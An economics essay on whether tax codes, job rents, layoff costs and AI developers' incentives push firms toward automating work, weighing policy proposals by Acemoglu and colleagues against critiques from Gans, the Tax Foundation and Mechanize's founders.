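Markets probably favour automation too much in some situations. Governments tax workers more heavily than machines, firms can profit from automating well-paid jobs even when total output falls, and displaced workers suffer losses that their employers don't. Economists have estimated the size of the first two effects, at least for older kinds of automation. There is much less evidence that AI developers build the wrong tools. Policies that change the relative cost of people and machines are therefore better supported than policies that require officials to identify pro-worker tools.

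### Taxes on people and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that American taxes lead firms to automate more than is good for society. Brookings' summary of the same title gives an effective tax rate of over 28.5 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment and software. An MIT Sloan article by Brown gives an average rate on labour of 25 per cent over several decades. The rate on capital was about 15 per cent in the 1990s.

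Suppose a worker would do a task for $80 after tax, and a machine could do it for $100, almost none of which is tax. With a 28.5 per cent tax on labour, her employer would have to pay about $112 for her to receive $80, so it buys the machine and saves $12. But the $32 of tax would have gone to the government, so it isn't a cost to society as a whole. Society has therefore used $100 of machinery to save $80 of labour. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo think the ideal rates are 9 per cent on labour and 22 per cent on capital. The worker would then cost about $88, less than the machine, and would keep the task.

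In their estimates, moving to ideal taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The gain in jobs is large, but the rise in labour's share is only about an eighth of the six-point fall in the United States, so taxes can't be the main cause of that fall.

Economists have traditionally favoured low taxes on capital because they expect investors to respond to tax more than workers do. But according to BloombergQuint's *To protect good jobs, end tax breaks for job-killing technology*, Acemoglu and his co-authors say historical evidence shows fairly similar responses, and the tax rates they consider ideal depend on this similarity. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, disputes their comparison of tax rates and argues that taxing machinery more would slow wage growth. The task model partly supports the claim about wages, since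 wages in it rise more when firms can add machines freely.

Congress has since moved further from the rates they recommend. Firms normally deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profit over several years, but full expensing lets them deduct it all at once. The share they could deduct immediately had dropped to 40 per cent when Congress restored it to 100 per cent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours expensing, notes that the change is permanent and also covers research and development. The Congressional Research Service found that tax on the return from a new investment is now lowest for intangible assets, followed by equipment.

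Expensing, which lets a firm deduct a machine's full cost at once, lowers the machine's effective price modestly. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 for a machine, faces the 21 per cent corporate tax rate and discounts the future at 7 per cent a year. If it deducts the cost in five equal yearly instalments, starting a year later, the deductions are worth about $82,000 today. Deducting everything at once is worth $100,000, so the firm gains 21 per cent of the $18,000 difference, or about $3,800. Compared with deducting 40 per cent at once and the rest in instalments, the gain is about $2,300. This would change a firm's decision only if the machine and the workers cost nearly the same, but those are the cases of so-so automation that harm workers most.

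Many employers pay for AI by subscription or by use rather than buying it as equipment, so they deduct the bill immediately, just as they deduct wages. Expensing equipment mainly helps the companies that own the data centres. Employers' tax advantage from using AI instead of workers comes from payroll tax, which adds $7,650 to a typical $100,000 wage bill and nothing to a $100,000 AI bill.

A higher tax on equipment would raise the price of tools that augment workers, such as pulse oximeters, as well as machines that automate their work, such as industrial robots. Lower taxes on labour would be a better remedy, because they would make people cheaper to employ without requiring anyone to classify the tools. However, the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also consider a special tax on automation, but tax officials would have to decide whether software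 that drafts reports automates an engineer's job or augments it.

### Automating well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, for reasons other than scarce skill or unpleasant conditions. Economists call this extra pay a rent. An employer may pay it to motivate staff, or because of a union contract or a licensing rule. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows how rents can lead firms to automate even when this reduces total output.

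Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour, 35 per cent more than the $20 she would earn elsewhere. A machine can do an hour of her work for $24, so her employer saves $3 by switching. But the economy spends $24 on the machine to free an hour of her time that is worth only $20 in other work, so total output falls by $4.

| Cost of the machine | Employer gains | Worker loses | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
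| $24 | $3 | $7 | −$4 |
| $18 | $9 | $7 | +$2 |

Automation is inefficient whenever the machine costs between $20 and $27. The worker could prevent it by accepting a wage of $23, and if employers and workers could always make such deals, the inefficiency would disappear. But if her wage is meant to motivate her, cutting it may defeat that purpose, and a national contract may forbid the cut.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as we would expect if automation eliminates the jobs with the highest rents. They also estimated rents from pay differences between industries and occupations, from the pay people lost after being laid off, and from quit rates, since people rarely leave a job that pays unusually well. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs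 that paid about 35 per cent more than they could earn elsewhere.

They estimate that the cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the whole period, but that inefficient automation offset 60 to 90 per cent of this gain, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. These estimates depend on measuring rents correctly. A worker may earn more than similar people because she is better at her job in ways the data don't record. Part of what looks like a rent would then be pay for skill, and automating her job would waste less than the estimates imply.

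That distinction also limits how far the argument applies to AI. If a London taxi driver earns more because few people have learned the streets, an app that finds the route saves real effort, so this theory gives no reason to object to it. If he earns more because the city limits licences, part of his pay is a rent. Many of the professionals whose work AI can now do, such as doctors and lawyers, have both scarce skills and licences, and nobody has separated how much each adds to their pay well enough to say how much AI is likely to waste.

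In this example, a firm would make the efficient choice if it had to compensate the worker for the $7 she loses. The $24 machine would then cost $31, more than her $27 wage, so she would keep the job. The $18 machine would cost $25, so the firm would still adopt it. Severance pay works roughly this way. But high severance costs may lead employers to hire fewer people, and severance doesn't help those who never get hired, such as the young people now missing from occupations exposed to AI.

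### The costs of losing a job

A displaced worker may spend months looking for work, during which the government loses her taxes and may pay her benefits. Suppose her employer replaces her with a machine that costs $49,000 a year instead of $50,000, and she is out of work for six months. At a tax rate of 28.5 per cent, the government loses about $7,100, or about seven years of the employer's savings. If the machine cost $30,000, the employer's savings would exceed the lost tax after about four months.

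Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reach the same conclusion with a full model. The last tasks that firms automate add little to productivity but still displace workers, so employment ends up too low. They find that if Congress couldn't introduce the ideal taxes, more modest reforms could still raise employment by 1.1 to 2 per cent, and an additional tax on automation would then help.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that this leaves out the useful things people do after a machine takes over their old task. The objection is good if cashiers soon find other work, but weaker for a mechanic who never finds another job that uses his skills. American employers already bear some of the cost of layoffs, because states charge higher unemployment insurance taxes to firms whose former workers have claimed more benefits.

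### What AI companies choose to build

Taxes and rents affect the firms that buy AI, but Acemoglu and colleagues think that developers also have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies have learned to build automation software and sell it to large businesses, so they tend to build more of it. Start-ups often hope to sell their technology, or themselves, to those companies. A tool that creates new expert work may take years to develop, while automation software is ready to sell. Earlier choices therefore make some later ones easier, a pattern called path dependence.

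In his July 2026 essay in Huxiu, Acemoglu adds that technology leaders tend to underestimate human skills. He also argues that a technical breakthrough doesn't guarantee good products, citing Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the dictation program he used. Consumers hardly benefited from it in the two decades after 1997 because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

The pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may also push developers toward automation. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A researcher who considers this the field's highest goal will probably be less interested in building a better assistant for electricians. Acemoglu and colleagues call the pursuit of AGI an ideology, and admit that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change it.

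They also acknowledge that no authoritative figures show how much investment goes to automation, and they call their own view an informal assessment. The same general-purpose model can power either the Assistant or the Automator, so a developer's spending on models shows little about how employers will use them. Use of Claude.ai has stayed split almost evenly between automation and augmentation. Pricing could still favour automation, because a company that charges for the amount of text its model processes usually earns more from an agent that does a whole job than from an assistant that answers a few questions.

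Augmenting tools may also be scarce because they are less profitable, or because investors expect better AI to replace them soon. A tool that costs $10 million to develop and then earns $3 million a year has to stay useful for more than three years to recover its cost. An investor who expects an AI agent to do the whole job in two years will turn it down, which is the correct decision if the forecast is right. Acemoglu and colleagues want society to prepare for several possible futures, which is sensible for a government because it has to consider people whose careers may last 40 years. But a company's different forecast is not in itself a market failure.

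### What is the market mispricing?

Gans argues that before a government promotes one kind of AI, someone should identify what the market is mispricing. Economists did this with fossil fuels, which they decided were a problem because the price left out the cost of pollution. Gans calls the proposals of Acemoglu and colleagues a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies" with no obvious link to a cause.

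Some of their nine proposals do have one:

| Policy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Shape AI in health care and education | Weak demand for augmenting tools, in sectors where the government pays much of the bill |
| Build AI expertise in government | None directly |
| Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Path dependence, and firms' reluctance to pay for findings that rivals can use |
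| Award public money through competitive prizes | None directly |
| Tax labour and capital more equally | The tax gap, and part of the cost of job loss |
| Promote competition between AI companies | Dominant firms' influence on what others build |
| Give workers a voice | Automation meant to capture rents, and intrusive monitoring |
| Discourage "expertise theft" | Use of people's know-how without payment |
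| Loosen occupational licensing | None of the claimed biases, although it may reduce rents |

Competitive prizes and expertise within government help carry out other policies well. A health department that can't tell a good diagnostic tool from a bad one will waste its money, but hiring experts doesn't correct a distorted price. Licensing reform helps newcomers use expertise-levelling tools, though many incumbents won't see the reform as pro-worker. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, it could also reduce inefficient automation, because employers have less reason to automate a licensed job once licensing no longer keeps its pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere.

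More competition would probably lower the price of AI. That would let newcomers keep more of the gain from a levelling tool, but it would also make automation cheaper, so competition would not necessarily make AI more augmenting. In his July essay, Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising to weaken the dominant companies' business model. This tax is even less directly connected to work, since it doesn't change what an airline would pay for the Automator.

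The list also contains nothing that directly makes firms bear the cost of job loss or rewards them for training people who may leave for a rival, although both problems pass Gans's test.

### Buying AI for hospitals and schools

Governments can influence a sector without correcting prices if they are already its main customer. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Public money covers 92 per cent of school spending and 39 per cent of higher education spending.

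Public money has spread technology in health care and education before. In 2009 Congress introduced payments and penalties to encourage hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had such records at the time, and within a decade almost all did. The E-Rate subsidy programme has helped schools and libraries pay for internet access since the 1990s, and by 2021, 95 per cent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi.

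These programmes got technology installed, which is easier than improving the jobs of the people who use it. Many doctors complain that electronic records keep them typing when they could be talking to patients. A purchaser who wanted augmentation would have to pay for results, for instance by requiring a trial that measured total staff time, patients' health and how well staff worked without the tool.

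Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest government insurance programmes, could set payment rates for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI support. This would create demand for nurses' work as well as for the software. The policy would work only where licensing rules let nurses provide the care, and the American Medical Association has for decades opposed wider powers for nurse practitioners. Doctors might lose some of their pay premium, so the case for the policy rests more on helping patients and nurses than on making everyone's expertise more valuable.

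Public research money could support the design of such tools. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. It now has less influence because industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. But research on helping people notice an AI's mistakes is a good use for the money, since every employer could use the results and no single developer would earn their full value.

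Acemoglu and colleagues suggest prize competitions because officials may back the wrong project. China encourages fierce competition among the firms it subsidises, and most of them fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

### Bargaining over AI

Workers know which tasks a tool does badly and what they would lose if it replaced them. Managers may ignore both if they want to weaken a union or capture rents. But a union that bargains only over pay can make excessive automation worse. In the earlier example, raising the wage from $27 to $30 would give the employer a reason to buy a $29 machine.

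Unions can therefore also gain from bargaining over technology. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that raises pay by about 62 per cent over six years and restricts port automation. The restrictions protect the dockworkers' rents, but they may also block machines that would cut costs by more than the workers would lose, in which case the rest of the economy would pay more for shipping.

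Hollywood screenwriters reached a different kind of agreement after their 2023 strike. Studios couldn't require writers to use AI and had to tell them if material they received was AI-generated. AI-generated text also didn't count as source material, so a studio couldn't have AI produce a rough draft and then pay a writer less for adapting it. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed. The contract protected writers' credit and pay, but it couldn't guarantee how many writers the studios would hire.

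German law gives employees a say in how employers introduce monitoring technology, without the need to strike. Staff elect works councils, and an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to introduce equipment that can monitor behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. This arrangement suits tools such as the cleaners' assistant, because the council can negotiate who sees the camera's data. But councils represent existing employees, so they may accept hiring cuts that protect those employees' jobs.

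Acemoglu and colleagues also want health and safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring where these put workers at risk. Such rules would protect people without a union or a works council, including many delivery drivers.

### Who owns a worker's expertise?

Companies train AI on the work of writers, artists and translators, and increasingly on records of how their own employees do their jobs, as with the best agents in the call centre. Acemoglu and colleagues note that few people would willingly train an apprentice who was meant to replace them. The mispricing here is clear, because companies use valuable know-how without paying for it, which gives experts less reason to develop or share it.

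Copyright offers limited protection. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over its downloading of pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission. Most employees have an even weaker claim, because their employer usually owns what they produce at work.

In his July essay, Acemoglu proposes a market in high-quality data, in which experts would create examples and sell them. But experts who own their data individually might earn very little from it. Suppose ten experts each earn a premium of $20,000 a year and have ten years left to work. If an AI learned to do their job, they would lose $2 million in total. The developer needs only one expert's records, though, and each expert knows that if she refuses to sell, someone else will, and she will lose her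 premium anyway. She is then better off accepting even a few thousand dollars, so the price could fall far below the group's total loss.

The experts would do better if they negotiated together, as screenwriters do. The developer would then have to offer at least $2 million, and would go ahead only if the AI were worth more than that. This bargaining power could also let a profession keep useful tools from its customers or less expert workers who would gain from them.

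### Can anyone steer innovation?

All of this assumes that policy can change which technologies people develop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that it can't for long. Their argument deserves an answer, although they have a commercial interest in its conclusion. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy" (announcement quoted in Zvi, *You Better Mechanize*).

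Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Each technology seems to appear soon after its prerequisites do, whoever is working on it. They accept that societies can give up a technology if there is a good substitute, as the United States largely did with nuclear power. But many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. They think the world has avoided human cloning because its advantages would take decades to appear.

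Full automation, they argue, is more like nuclear weapons, because countries that refused it would fall far behind. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that AI will augment people for a while and then replace them.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies have often left useful inventions unused. The peoples of Mesoamerica, for example, put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. He also objects that nothing could disprove the theory, because its supporters can say that any technology people gave up lacked decisive advantages.

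Simultaneous invention shows that the telephone would have arrived without Bell, but it is weaker evidence that policy can't redirect invention, because a tax or subsidy changes the incentives of every inventor at once. Barnett and colleagues also concede that regulation can delay a technology, and a delay can matter more to workers than whether the technology eventually arrives. If full automation of aircraft repair arrived in 15 years instead of five, a 50-year-old mechanic could stay in his trade until he retired.

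### How far does clean energy carry over?

Renewable energy is Drago's best example of redirected innovation. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when fossil fuels were much cheaper, and now solar and wind can compete on cost. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, though Drago puts their share at close to half.

Solar subsidies worked partly because manufacturers learned from experience. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time total production doubled. If solar power starts four times as expensive as coal, its price has to fall by three-quarters to match coal, which takes between six and seven doublings (0.8^6 = 0.26 and 0.8^7 = 0.21). After that, buyers choose it without a subsidy.

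Prices also influence what inventors work on. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that when fuel became more expensive, carmakers patented more electric and hybrid technology and less petrol-engine technology. Firms that had specialised in petrol engines tended to keep patenting petrol-engine technology, the kind of path dependence that Acemoglu and colleagues suspect in AI.

AI differs from clean energy in several ways that weaken the comparison. Governments can measure carbon dioxide by the tonne, but they have no measure of how pro-worker a tool is, and the same software can help a cleaner or control her. Research on clean energy also does little to improve coal plants, whereas a better AI model improves both the Assistant and the Automator.

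Most importantly, solar power had to overtake a mature competitor, whereas automation is still getting cheaper. An augmenting tool may therefore never become competitive without support. If the costs of both fall by 20 per cent a year, a tool that starts out twice as expensive as automation stays twice as expensive. Governments might then have to support augmentation permanently, at a cost that would grow with the amount of work involved.

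Augmentation has the best prospects where people add something customers would pay for anyway, or where a temporary barrier holds back a good tool. Drago favours acting now, while most people still earn wages and can pay for tools that keep them employable. The market for such tools would shrink if many people lost their incomes.

His other main example, the space race, resembles public purchasing more than a tax. The Apollo programme gave makers of integrated circuits a reliable customer before a large commercial market existed. Hospitals could do the same for AI that supports nurses. But Apollo's engineers knew exactly what they needed the circuits to do, whereas a health department would first have to decide what counts as good support for a nurse.

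### Who should decide?

In October 2026, Acemoglu posted seven daily questions about AI on Twitter. Gans collected them with his replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

Acemoglu first asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue badly specified goals and malfunction as people demand more of them. In the article he linked to, he also asked whose goals AI serves, since the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers and people in poorer countries. Gans agrees that it matters whose goals AI serves, because someone always chooses what an AI system is trained to achieve, and the public may not notice that person's biases. But Gans thinks AI can be both distorted and superintelligent.

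Acemoglu and Gans disagree about the remedy. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that these limits would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Under that policy, he says, the public might never have heard of today's AI. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies already do with people's faults. He admits he is biased, because he is involved in an AI teaching start-up that strict rules might have prevented.

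On his second question, about democracy, Acemoglu argues that if AI will transform jobs, politics and daily life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He lists the arguments for leaving that decision to experts: politics is too polarised, most citizens don't understand AI well enough, competition between companies and countries will keep it on a good path, and today's AI leaders are responsible enough to trust. He finds many of these unconvincing. He says that polarisation can be overcome and that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

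Acemoglu and Gans both worry about a small group making choices for everyone. Acemoglu is concerned about the AI companies and the experts around them, while Gans fears that heavy restrictions would create another such group. Voters could do a good deal through their legislature without choosing between technologies. It can decide how heavily to tax work, what a dismissed employee is owed and who may see a worker's data, and then let employers and workers experiment within those rules.

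Fixing problems afterwards, as Gans prefers, works best when people notice the harm quickly and can undo it. If an AI office assistant wastes everyone's time, staff will complain and the company can cancel the subscription. But a hospital that stops training juniors this year may not run short of experts until the 2040s, when it could no longer undo the harm.
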